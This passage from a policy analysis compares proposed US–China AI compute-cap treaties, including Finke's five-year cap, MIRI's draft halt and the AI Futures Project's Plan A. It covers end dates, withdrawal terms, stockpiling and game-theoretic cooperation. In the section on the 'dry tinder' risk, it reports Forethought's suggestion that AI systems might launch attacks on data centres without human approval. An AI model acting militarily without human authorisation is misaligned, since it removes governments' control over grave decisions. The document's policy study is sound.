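| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
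| Conditions that members write later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A time limit is easy to check, but AI may be just as dangerous when the limit expires as it was when the treaty began. Progress in safety is the most accurate condition and probably the hardest to define. A council of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might weigh unemployment against the risk of rogue AI differently from the council, and might not want to give up the decision.

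A narrower test could measure whether attackers can get harmful answers out of a model. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking one system and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If members had made the first result the condition for raising a ceiling, they would have raised it too early.

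Some conditions would also give one state control over when the limits end. If members agreed to relax the ceiling after a period without AI-related incidents, a state that wanted to keep it could cause an incident. If they agreed to relax it once a global AI project formed, any state whose membership was required could keep the ceiling in force by staying out. A trailing power should be wary of any condition that the leading power can block.

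Finke proposes setting up a new organisation that spends the five years working out the conditions. The members then decide whether to accept them. If they cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

This default suits a trailing power. In the worked example of a rising state under a cap, a five-year treaty was worth +5 to that state and a seven-year treaty was worth 0, so it would refuse the extension unless the other side offered something in return. But if it accepts the new conditions, it gives up a known end date for a safety test that may take decades to pass. It therefore has the most bargaining power in year five, before it agrees to the conditions, much as the states without nuclear weapons did before the 1995 conference extended the NPT indefinitely.

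### Why four months' notice?

Finke designed the withdrawal clause for a threat from outside the agreement. A country that never signed might buy enough chips to train a model at the ceiling and start building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the shortest planned time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. A member that gave notice on the day construction started would be out of the agreement by the time even the fastest builder had finished. If the member detected the construction two months late, the outsider could have a two-month head start.

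Four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. Peacock and colleagues found that states were much less likely to sign environmental agreements that required less than twelve months' notice, and a short period might also put some governments off an AI agreement.

A member could also use the clause against another member, since treaties with this wording usually let the departing state judge whether events are extraordinary. As with the ABM Treaty, a quick exit would help the United States more, because it has far more chips to use on one model once the ceiling is gone.

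Finke would leave out the withdrawal right if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke's reasons are the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

The paper's appendix makes the Washington Naval Treaty look more durable than it was. It puts Japan's notice of withdrawal at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave notice less than 13 years after signing. The appendix also gives the NPT's notice period as six months instead of three, and dates New START's extension to a month before the treaty was due to expire, although it took effect two days before. These errors do not affect the four-month recommendation, which is based on construction times, but the case for dropping withdrawal relies partly on the Washington treaty's record.

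A better argument for dropping the right to withdraw is that, in the worked example, free exit was worth little more to the trailing power than a firm five-year term, which also binds the leading power. China might reasonably prefer five years with no exit for either side, as long as it could trust the end date and had a lawful way to respond if the United States cheated.

### A halt with no end date

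MIRI's treaty is much stricter. Under Article IV of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, members may not train a new model with more than 10^24 operations or further train an existing one with more than 10^23. They need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They must also keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility that international inspectors monitor.

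The ceiling is low even compared with older models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train. A developer running 1,000 H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed could reach the ceiling in 29 days, and China has the equivalent of about two million H100s. The American advantage in chips would therefore hardly matter for training new models.

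MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that their version of the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A Chinese negotiator might disagree, because companies could go on using their existing models and the treaty would not oblige them to share these with other countries. The United States would keep its better models and more chips to run them on. The treaty would stop the gap from growing, but it would also stop China from closing it by training new models.

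China could not get around this by finding better algorithms, as it could under Finke's cap, because MIRI's treaty bans research that would make AI more capable or more efficient to train. Scher and colleagues argue that without this ban, a limit on computation would soon stop working, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need less than half a percent of the original amount after five years.

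### Reviewing and leaving the MIRI treaty

Members would hold a review conference every three years, but amending the main text would need every member's consent. The numerical limits would be easier to change. The technical staff of a new international agency could propose a different ceiling, and a majority of its 15-seat executive council could approve it. In an emergency, the agency's head could change the ceiling immediately for 30 days.

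The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the executive council, and other countries would compete for the remaining ten. Neither the United States nor China would have a veto over the ceiling, which both would probably find hard to accept. Scher and colleagues instead propose a council that starts with only those two countries. If each had one vote, China could block a stricter limit but would need American consent for a looser one.

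Under the exit terms, a state may withdraw on twelve months' notice by citing extraordinary events, a condition worded almost the same as in the ABM Treaty. During those twelve months, it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other members may still take "Protective Actions" against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These can include sabotage through cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres.

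Under these terms, China would leave with fewer chips than it had when it signed and could face attack if it tried to catch up. The clause treats the two countries alike, since the United States would have to surrender even more chips if it left, but the clause would do almost nothing to reassure a trailing power that its inferiority was temporary.

The harsh terms follow from the treaty's premise that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If that premise is right, letting a state leave with its data centres would defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty would also deny large numbers of AI chips to countries that never joined. That might persuade many smaller countries to sign, but it is less likely to persuade China, whose participation MIRI needs to enforce the rule on anyone else.

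### Does an indefinite halt need an exit plan?

Finke points out that most proposals to limit AI expect the limits to end but pay little attention to how. Scher and colleagues do list some possible conditions for lifting the halt:

- a field of safety research with years of success behind it
- wide agreement among experts that methods for controlling superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
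- a cautious global AI project under international monitoring

They leave the details open and, unlike Finke, do not assign any body to write them. A trailing power could not tell from this list whether the halt would last five years or fifty.

The AI Futures Project argues that the lack of a plan is dangerous in itself. *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the group's warning that treaties do not last forever and that even a well-run halt could collapse within about a decade and set off another race. In the group's view, the best version of a halt is one in which governments admit this from the start, stop making frontier AI more capable, take several years to agree on a safe way forward, and then resume.

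Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt and let world leaders shorten it than prepare for a short one and let them extend it.

This is a reasonable way to treat uncertainty about safety, but it doesn't account for the difference between the two sides' positions. China could not shorten the halt alone, and the United States would have less reason to agree to shorten it if it was content with its lead. A treaty could put an end date on the unequal effects while leaving the ban on superintelligence permanent. For example, members could agree that American companies must share or retire their best existing models after five years if the halt is still in force. MIRI's treaty has no such term.

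### A slowdown in which China catches up

Plan A would address inequality differently, by reducing China's disadvantage while the agreement was in force. The AI Futures Project describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's individual authors give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

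*Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out the main steps of the scenario, some of which Alexander wrote. In the late 2020s the two governments declare their AI chips and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train better models under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on safety. If all goes well, they begin developing superintelligence around 2040.

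Companies must also publish their training algorithms, which removes much of the American lead in research. And China's share of the world's computing power grows. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the shares that the scenario assumes:

| | United States | China | Other countries | American computing power relative to China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 times |
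| In 2040, with the deal in force | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 times |
| Reserves left after a breakdown | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 times |

Alexander thinks China would agree to Plan A because it shares some of the American fears about AI and because an "enforced tie" would be an improvement if it is losing the race. Plan A therefore appeals to a trailing state that expects to fall further behind, which should want the treaty to last. A trailing state that is confident of catching up wants a sunset clause so that the restrictions end soon.

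The agreement is temporary for practical reasons. The scenario estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander reports its calculation that a government would need more than ten years to build a dangerous AI in secret with the remaining 1.5 percent. As chips and algorithms improved, a secret project would need less equipment and become harder to find. The scenario therefore calls for finishing the important safety work within a decade or two.

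The agreement might not survive that long. According to Friedman, the authors put the chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, and the agreement would have about a 72 percent chance of reaching a five-year end date in good condition. The 48 percent estimate is the authors' own judgement, and the few precedents vary widely. Alexander contrasts the START treaties, which lasted for decades, with the short-lived Iran nuclear deal.

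### What China would keep if Plan A collapsed

Plan A has a rule for restoring the earlier balance of computing power if the deal ends, which most arms treaties lack. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China builds its own in Canada, within reach of American forces. If the deal ends, each government is supposed to destroy its data centres before the other can seize them. Each also keeps a reserve of chips in "cold storage" that its rival cannot easily destroy. The reserves match what the countries had before the deal, so the United States again has ten times as much computing power as China.

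This rule mainly reassures the leading power. The United States could let China catch up for ten years without fearing that China would then leave and keep the gains. However, the United States would not recover its whole lead. Forethought points out that China would still know the latest algorithms and probably how to make the best chips.

For China, the rule works almost like a sunset clause in reverse. The weaker side is usually freed from an unequal limit when a treaty expires, but when Plan A ends, China loses the near-equality that persuaded it to sign. The loss would be larger if China's share of computing power would have grown without the deal. If that share would have risen by half a percentage point a year from 8 percent in 2030, it would have reached 13 percent by 2040, but the reserve would still leave China with 8 percent. China would then have had more computing power if it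 had never signed, though the deal would have given it knowledge and perhaps safety in the meantime.

The rule also changes who can threaten to leave. By 2040 a breakdown would raise the American share of the two countries' combined computing power from 64 percent to 91 percent, and an American president could use that prospect to seek concessions. China would have more to lose by complaining about American violations. Forethought doubts that China would be willing to respond to a violation by destroying both sides' data centres, since that would leave it further behind in the race that followed.

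The United States would not end the deal lightly, because it too would lose nearly all its data centres. Forethought argues that the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and that by then these could make up most of the physical economy. A threat to cause that much destruction to win a better trade deal would not be very credible. The danger for China is greatest early on, when there is less to destroy and its own gains are still small.

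A fairer reversion rule could let the reserves change over time. If the 2040 reserves were halfway between the old shares and the current ones, the United States would have 57.5 percent and China 14 percent. China would keep part of what it had gained, and the United States would still have about four times China's share. The governments could raise China's reserve a little each year that it passed inspections, which would reward compliance and give the United States less to gain from leaving early.

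Another option is to make recovery slow for everyone. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that supply them, and estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. Scher and colleagues think it might take a decade or more, but they left dismantling out of their own agreement because they wanted people to keep using existing AI. One of Plan A's authors replied to the reader that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a bigger advantage if nobody else could make more. A trailing power would have to decide whether it trusted inspectors to find such a stock.

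### Who decides when the two sides disagree?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that Plan A explains how each government could destroy the other's data centres but not how they would settle disputes before that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns while it works. Chinese regulators think the research is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies to American companies.

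The essay argues that agreements exist to narrow this kind of bargaining. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing what rules would apply in a dispute. Rules that both sides would accept are also hard to write, because each would object to giving other countries the deciding vote.

In reply, one of the scenario's authors writes that the group debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author argues that even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present, when neither government can see what the other is doing.

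The reply is fair as a comparison with having no agreement, but the critic's concern is whether the two governments would sign. A basic procedure is easy to write, as MIRI's proposed treaty shows, but the United States and China would resist letting other countries make the final decision. Under that treaty, a member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer did not settle the matter, the executive council could order extra monitoring, require the member to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

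For a trailing power, the lack of rules matters most in the early years. Decisions in the scenario are "weighted by bargaining clout", and in 2031 the United States would still have more clout. If China expected its influence to grow, it could ask for fixed rules at first and looser ones later, while the United States would prefer the opposite.

### Would China want Plan A?

The same essay argues that China probably will not feel it needs rescuing. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, solar panels, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other industries. A confident government might not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it does not expect.

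Plan A concedes that this would weaken China's reasons to want a deal, but adds that it would strengthen those of the United States. The side that is falling behind usually has more to gain from a slowdown. This is true of an agreement that leads to a tie, but the timing is awkward. The United States has little reason to offer equality while China is far behind, and once China has nearly caught up, it has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for equality it expects to reach anyway. The two governments are most likely to agree somewhere in between, or when both are so worried about AI that their relative positions matter less.

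The critic also suggests that China might one day want to trigger the destruction of data centres if its economy depended on them less than America's did. That would weaken the American reassurance. Chip reserves would also be a poor measure of what each side would have left, since how quickly it could rebuild would depend on factories and electricity.

### Would Washington accept it?

Forethought's other big worry about Plan A is that it would strengthen China. If the deal broke down and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would have much more computing power than it has today and the same algorithms as the United States. Even if both sides did destroy data centres, China's industrial strength might help it win the race to rebuild. Forethought still thinks Plan A would lower the risk of AI takeover more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance, but would like versions that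 preserve more of the current balance between the two countries.

Such changes would make the plan more acceptable in Washington but less so in Beijing. For example, the United States could ask for China to get a smaller share of new chips, but the promise of near-equality is one of China's main reasons to sign.

Other American critics doubt that any rules agreed with China would restrain both sides equally. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that AI regulation is more likely to hold back the United States, because China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding enforcement. To address this concern, Plan A assumes that each side will cheat if it can, and would let inspectors check data centres and new chips directly. Inspection is a stronger safeguard than a promise in a trade agreement, but it relies on monitoring technology that is still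 in development.

Friedman's more basic complaint is that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy needs. Plan A openly assumes that US leaders always make good choices, while its portrayal of China is meant as a prediction. Plan A also predicts strong opposition from the leading American AI companies. The scenario is therefore more informative about whether China might accept a generous offer than about whether the United States would make one.

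### What governments and companies have said

At the World Economic Forum in 2026, according to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower AI development but questioned whether an international agreement was feasible. Their support matters because governments would rely on companies to carry out any cap, but it does not show that they would accept a particular ceiling or a five-year term.

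The two governments have discussed AI in more general terms. In 2025 the Chinese government released a global action plan calling for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI. The two countries planned a dialogue on AI for September 2026, with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leading the American delegation. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned beforehand against expecting a treaty. It urged the two sides to share their concerns about losing control of AI and to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Negotiators would have to agree on what to slow down and how to check it before an end date or a right to leave could make much difference to whether China signed.

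## Would a fixed end date set off a race in AI compute?

A fixed end date would probably make both sides prepare, because each would know when the other could start using more chips. How much they prepared would depend on what the treaty let them store and whether they expected any restraint to continue afterwards. The side that makes more AI chips, currently the United States, would gain most from such a race. A trailing power might still end up less far behind than it would have been without a treaty.

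### How cooperation can unravel

Game theorists use backward induction to study agreements with a known end. They work out what each side would do at the last step, then reason back to the present.

Suppose two states agree to a five-year compute cap. Each year, both get 2 if they both comply and 0 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other loses 3. In year five, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both can foresee this in year four. Complying then won't make the other side comply in year five, so they cheat in year four too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so each side gets 0 from a treaty that could have given it 10.

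Real people often do better than this. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) notes that players in experiments achieve some cooperation even when they know which round is the last, and explains this by their uncertainty about each other. If my rival might keep its word as long as I keep mine, I have a reason to comply while many years remain. That reason weakens as the end approaches, so a five-year cap might hold well for three or four years and then become fragile.

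### When the last day matters less

An uncertain end date can encourage compliance. If complying is worth 2 a year and there is always an even chance that the treaty will last another year, complying is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, or 4 in total. A state would then comply if it could gain 3 by cheating once, but not if it could gain 5.

*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) uses similar payoffs to show that having no end date is not enough to sustain cooperation. In its example, the chance that the game continues starts high and gradually falls towards one half. If cheating brings 5, cooperation never begins, because both players can foresee a time when cheating will be the better choice. If it brings 4, they can cooperate. Cooperation under an indefinite compute treaty could fail in the same way if both governments expected the treaty to become less likely to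 last while the rewards for cheating stayed high.

A treaty with a fixed end date can also hold. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved that under weak conditions, players in a long enough game can sustain almost any average outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. The main condition is that players still have something to lose at the end, which requires more than one stable outcome.

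Suppose two outcomes are stable after the cap expires. Either both sides build quickly, which is worth 0 to each, or both hold back, which is worth 4 to each. If they expect restraint after a clean record and a race after any violation, a side that cheats in year five gains 1 but loses 4. Neither side cheats, so the unravelling never starts. The prospect of renewal can deter cheating in a similar way if both sides value it and each will renew only with a partner that has complied. New START allowed only one extension, so after it was extended in 2021, neither side could earn another by complying.

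For AI, the answer depends mainly on whether restraint would be stable once the limits ended. Each government might hold back as long as the other did if both feared losing control of AI in a race. But if either believed that the first to build superintelligence would dominate the world, it would race whatever the other did, and the argument for unravelling would apply again.

The two sides don't need equal stakes. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) extended the result to some games in which only one player has something to lose in the last round. If only China valued renewal, for example, the prospect of losing it could make China willing to reward or punish American behaviour beforehand, which would give the United States a reason to comply as well.

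A threat to race may not be believable, however, because both sides would still prefer restraint after a violation and might agree to forgive it. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, find that in very long games, the set of outcomes that survive renegotiation shrinks to either a single outcome or a range of efficient ones. Renegotiation therefore weakens some threats but does not always destroy cooperation.

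### Preparing without cheating

The unravelling argument is about breaking the rules, but a state can also prepare lawfully for an agreement's end, as navies did before 1937. Finke expects AI developers to do this if they are confident that nobody will renew the agreement. The limits might then have to cover preparation too, which would make them harder to enforce.

Preparing for the end date is more expensive if the treaty limits the number of chips a state may run, because any extra chips have to sit in storage. If it limits only the size of single training runs, developers can buy any number of chips, earn money with them, and switch them to one huge run when the limit ends. With a ceiling of 10^26 operations per run, a developer with 100,000 H100s could do 3.5 times that much in 100 days, and one with a million could do 35 times as much, so the leading power would hardly need to stockpile.

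Other preparations take longer. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, give these figures for everything except the chip factory:

| What a state might prepare | Time needed |
|---|---|
| AI data centre | About 24 months in the United States, from project approval to running chips; 13 months for the first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas |
| On-site power | One to two years in the United States, but two to three years or more for large gas turbines |
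| Large transformers | Over two years on average in North America, and up to five |
| New power plant on the US grid | About five and a half years, including 30 months for approval |
| Chip factory | About three and a half years for TSMC's first in Arizona, from the start of construction to volume production |

Most of these projects can be finished within a five-year term. A government that started early could have them ready on the last day, while one that noticed its rival's preparations a year before the end would struggle to match them.

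Storing chips for the whole term would be wasteful, because companies replace their servers every three to six years. Two years in a warehouse would use up a third to two thirds of a chip's normal working life. Leaving data centres idle would also be expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs about $550 million over its lifetime. Unless governments paid for storage, companies would probably do most of their stockpiling in the last year or two.

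The chips would also need electricity. In December 2025 the Abilene site was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts. Running a stockpile of a million would therefore take more than two gigawatts, about the output of two typical nuclear power plants. Inspectors would notice new power lines and cooling systems much more easily than crates of chips.

China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. But they estimate that its AI chip production in 2025 was only 1 to 4 percent of America's. Before an end date, the United States would mainly need to secure power and buildings, while China would need to build chip factories.

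Algorithmic research is the hardest kind of preparation to limit. Researchers could test new training methods on small models and save the large runs until after expiry. They would not know before then how well the methods worked at full scale, but they would lose little time once they could try them.

### A stockpiling example

Suppose a cap lets each side run 10 units of computing power for five years. The leading power can make 8 new units a year and the trailing power 2. For simplicity, assume that chips never wear out, production rates stay the same, and each side has enough electricity for all its chips.

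| | On expiry day: leader | On expiry day: trailing power | A year later: leader | A year later: trailing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty during the five years | 50 | 20 | 58 | 22 |
| Both stockpile for the last two years | 26 | 14 | 34 | 16 |
| Treaty bars stockpiling | 10 | 10 | 18 | 12 |

Two years of stockpiling puts the leader 12 units ahead as soon as the cap ends. A ban on stockpiling keeps the two sides level on that day, but the trailing power then falls behind by 6 units a year because the leader has more factories.

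In both cases, the trailing power ends up less far behind than it would without a treaty, when the gap would be 30 units after five years. Even if both sides stockpiled for the full term, they would only reach the totals they would have had without a treaty, 50 and 20, and each would have run 10 units in the meantime. The leader would have to make 20 units a year instead of 8 to reach 50 after two years of stockpiling.

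A government frightened by the deadline might pay for such an increase. The change would also be more abrupt than without a treaty, because the leader would go from running 10 units to 26 in a day instead of adding the other 16 over two years. Companies and governments would have less time to find out whether AI systems trained with that much computing power were safe.

If each side cares only about its relative position, both will stockpile. If the leader stockpiles, the trailing power can cut the gap from 16 units to 12 by doing the same. If the trailing power stockpiles, the leader can turn a deficit of 4 into a lead of 12 by stockpiling too. The leader would not welcome a ban, because it would lose that 12-unit lead. To get one, the trailing power would have to offer something in return or persuade the leader that a sudden race would endanger both of them.

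Electricity could change the result. If the leader had enough power to run only 6 of its 16 stored units, it would start with a total of 16 units against its rival's 14. A treaty that limited new power connections for AI could therefore restrain the United States more than China.

Suppose the production rates are reversed, so that the trailing power is behind in AI models but makes 8 units a year while the leader makes 2. If the treaty allows stockpiling, the trailing power has 26 units to the leader's 14 on expiry day. If it bans stockpiling, both have 10 on that day, and a year later the trailing power has 18 to the leader's 12. The end date lets the trailing power use its manufacturing advantage, and the sooner that date comes, the less the treaty sets it back. Without a treaty, it would have had 50 units to the leader's 20 after five years, so it would need some other benefit, such as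 greater safety, to have a reason to sign.

China is a long way from that position. At the highest estimate of its 2025 share, China would make about 0.3 units a year if the United States made 8. If China's production started at 3 percent of America's, that percentage would have to double every year for China to catch up in five years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026, which does not suggest such a rise. China could narrow the gap by importing chips, but US export controls limit how many it can buy. On hardware alone, an early end to an equal cap would favor the United States over China.

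### Forethought's "dry tinder"

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown, the two countries would keep building data centres while restraining improvements in AI software. An essay from Forethought warns that the growing stock of chips would fuel a much faster race if the agreement failed. The essay considers an unplanned collapse because Plan A has no fixed end date, but the chips would be just as dangerous if an agreement expired on schedule.

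| If the deal ends in | Computing power, relative to 2030 | Speed of AI progress, relative to a race in 2030 | Time to make what would have been a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

These figures combine two of the AI Futures Project's assumptions. The first is that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, then by 25% to 100% a year. The second is that once AI systems are improving their own software, every tenfold increase in computing power makes AI progress about five times faster.

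Small changes in these assumptions greatly change the 2040 figure. It ranges from about 240 to 1,600, depending on the growth rate used for the later years. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed of progress, the figure would be 16, and a year's progress would take about three weeks.

A reader of Forethought's essay objected that some steps take time however many chips are available. If researchers must wait a week for one result before designing the next experiment, ten experiments will take ten weeks. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of 600, but even a tenfold increase in speed would leave governments little time to react.

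Software would add to the sudden change. Under Plan A, companies must publish their new algorithms, including those governments consider too dangerous to use. A country that broke away could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. More countries and companies would also have enough computing power to start a fast race, so each would have more rivals to fear.

Forethought thinks a collapse could be more dangerous than never having tried Plan A. How much more depends on how dangerous an ordinary race would have been. If an ordinary race would almost certainly have ended in disaster, speeding it up would make little difference. If the risk of disaster was only 10 percent, because a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, the extra chips could make things much worse.

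The AI Futures Project's answer to this problem includes the threat that each country would destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* in the newsletter thezvi. The project also has reasons for letting computing power grow. Inspectors can track chips more easily than ideas, and developers with plenty of chips can use safer methods that need more computation. Forethought accepts that the safety benefit could be large enough to outweigh the danger.

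The threat would have to work very quickly, though. If a breakaway project could make a year's progress in a day, a few days of argument over whether it had broken the rules could be too long. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems might have to launch the attack without human approval, which governments would find hard to accept.

Forethought leans towards the opposite design, which would stop the building of new chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies relied on. The drawback is that improved software could leak to secret projects.

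A trailing power would also object to a freeze on chips and factories, which would remove much of the danger at the end of the treaty by keeping that power behind throughout. China would lose the larger share of computing power that Plan A offers it.

### What different exit terms would change

The table applies several possible remedies to the stockpiling example, in which the leader makes 8 units a year and the trailing power makes 2. In each treaty, the limits end or start to rise after five years.

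| Arrangement | Leader's advantage after five years | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 30 | 36 |
| Fixed end date, two years of stockpiling | 12 | 18 |
| No end date, one year's notice, stockpiling only after notice | 6 | 12 |
| No end date, two years' notice, stockpiling only after notice | 12 | 18 |
| Ban on stockpiling, or destruction of surplus chips before expiry | 0 | 6 |
| Cap rises to 14, then by 4 a year, after two years of stockpiling | 0 | 2 |

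### Dropping the date

If the treaty continues until a party gives notice, no party knows years in advance when to have its stockpile ready. A party that wants to leave must also take the blame for leaving. But a state could still stockpile chips before giving notice, so the results in the table depend on a ban on stockpiling until then.

Without a fixed end date, the trailing power would lose the assurance that the limits will end automatically. If withdrawing would do it serious harm, the treaty could be worse for it than no treaty, as in the earlier example of a rising state. It should therefore find out how its partners would react to a withdrawal before it gives up a fixed date.

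China might not mind giving up a fixed end date if the cap were equal and the United States still made far more chips. Keeping the cap in place would then protect China from a larger American build-up, and the United States would be the party asking for an end date.

### Lengthening the notice

A notice period longer than the time needed to build a data centre would let the remaining party respond before it fell behind. At the typical American building speed, that would be more than 24 months. Finke's four months, meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider, would be too short for this purpose.

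A longer notice period can make the problem worse if both sides are allowed to stockpile during it. In the example, extending the period from one year to two raises the leader's immediate advantage from 6 units to 12. A long notice period helps a slow producer only if the ban on stockpiling lasts until the final day.

The delay also makes a withdrawal right less useful to a rising state. If the state in the earlier example waited until its first loss, in year five, and then gave two years' notice, it would leave with a total of 0, which is no better than having no treaty. It could avoid this by giving notice earlier, but only if it could predict when the cap would start to harm it.

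### Limiting preparation

A ban on stored chips would require inspectors to follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two governments would order chip companies to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors to check. Investigators would trace older chips through sales records. Inspectors could also look for empty data centres with large power connections, but they could not stop researchers from thinking about better algorithms.

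The trailing power would benefit from such a ban as long as it was the slower producer. In the example, it is 6 units behind a year after the ban expires, compared with 36 without a treaty.

Chip factories are harder to deal with. If the treaty froze them, the trailing power would leave with the same weak industry it had when it signed, so an end date would do little to reassure it. If the treaty instead let the trailing power expand until it too could make 8 units a year, each side would have 18 units one year after expiry. The leading power could fairly object that a new factory is also preparation for a race. A compromise might let the trailing power build factories under inspection while both sides limited production.

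### Ending the cap in steps

With a rising cap, the leader could not switch on its whole stockpile at once. It would own 26 units after five years but could run only 14, the same number as the trailing power. A year later it would own 34 and run 18, while the trailing power would run all 16 of its units.

However, the leader's reserve would keep growing, because the leader makes 8 units a year and the cap rises by only 4. It would have 12 unused units at the start, 16 after one year and 20 after two. If the limits then disappeared, the jump would be larger than before. To prevent this, the treaty would have to raise the cap in bigger steps or limit production as well.

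A trailing power that was confident of overtaking would give up much of its expected lead under this remedy. If the production rates were reversed, then a year after the cap started to rise it would own 34 units but could run only 18, against the original leader's 16. It would lead by 34 to 16 with a single end date and by 58 to 22 with no treaty. A state that was less sure of overtaking might accept the steps as protection in case it failed to.

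### Reversion rules

A reversion rule could require both sides to return to 10 units by destroying their surplus chips. This would have the same effect as a ban on stockpiling, and checking compliance at the end might be easier than checking it throughout the term. But both sides would need to finish the destruction while the treaty still bound them, because a state that promised to destroy its chips after expiry would have a strong incentive to keep them.

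The level each side returns to matters more to the trailing power than the destruction. Equal reserves would keep it equal, as it was under the cap. Reserves based on shares before the treaty, as in Plan A, could leave it with fewer chips than if it had never signed, so they are the remedy most likely to deter a state that expects to rise from signing.

### Reviews that can change the cap

Regular reviews could raise the cap during the term, so that fewer unused chips would be ready to deploy when the term ended. If members made increases conditional on past compliance, the reviews could also give each side a reason to comply in the later years.

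The two governments might not agree on when an increase was safe. In a comment on the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author contrasts nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are in the air, with AI, where the warning might come from experts who disagree with each other.

A review date also gives companies and other interested groups a time to lobby, a danger Finke raises about the end of a fixed term. American companies with chips in storage would have a strong reason to ask for a higher cap, and China might suspect that the companies' needs were influencing the judgement of what is safe.

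Reviews that leave the end date in place do little harm to the trailing power, but they don't reassure it much if the leader can veto an increase. Increases that take effect on set dates unless both sides agree to stop them would reassure it more. In the worked example, even if the leader vetoed every change, the trailing power would be 12 units behind at the original end date, compared with 30 without a treaty.
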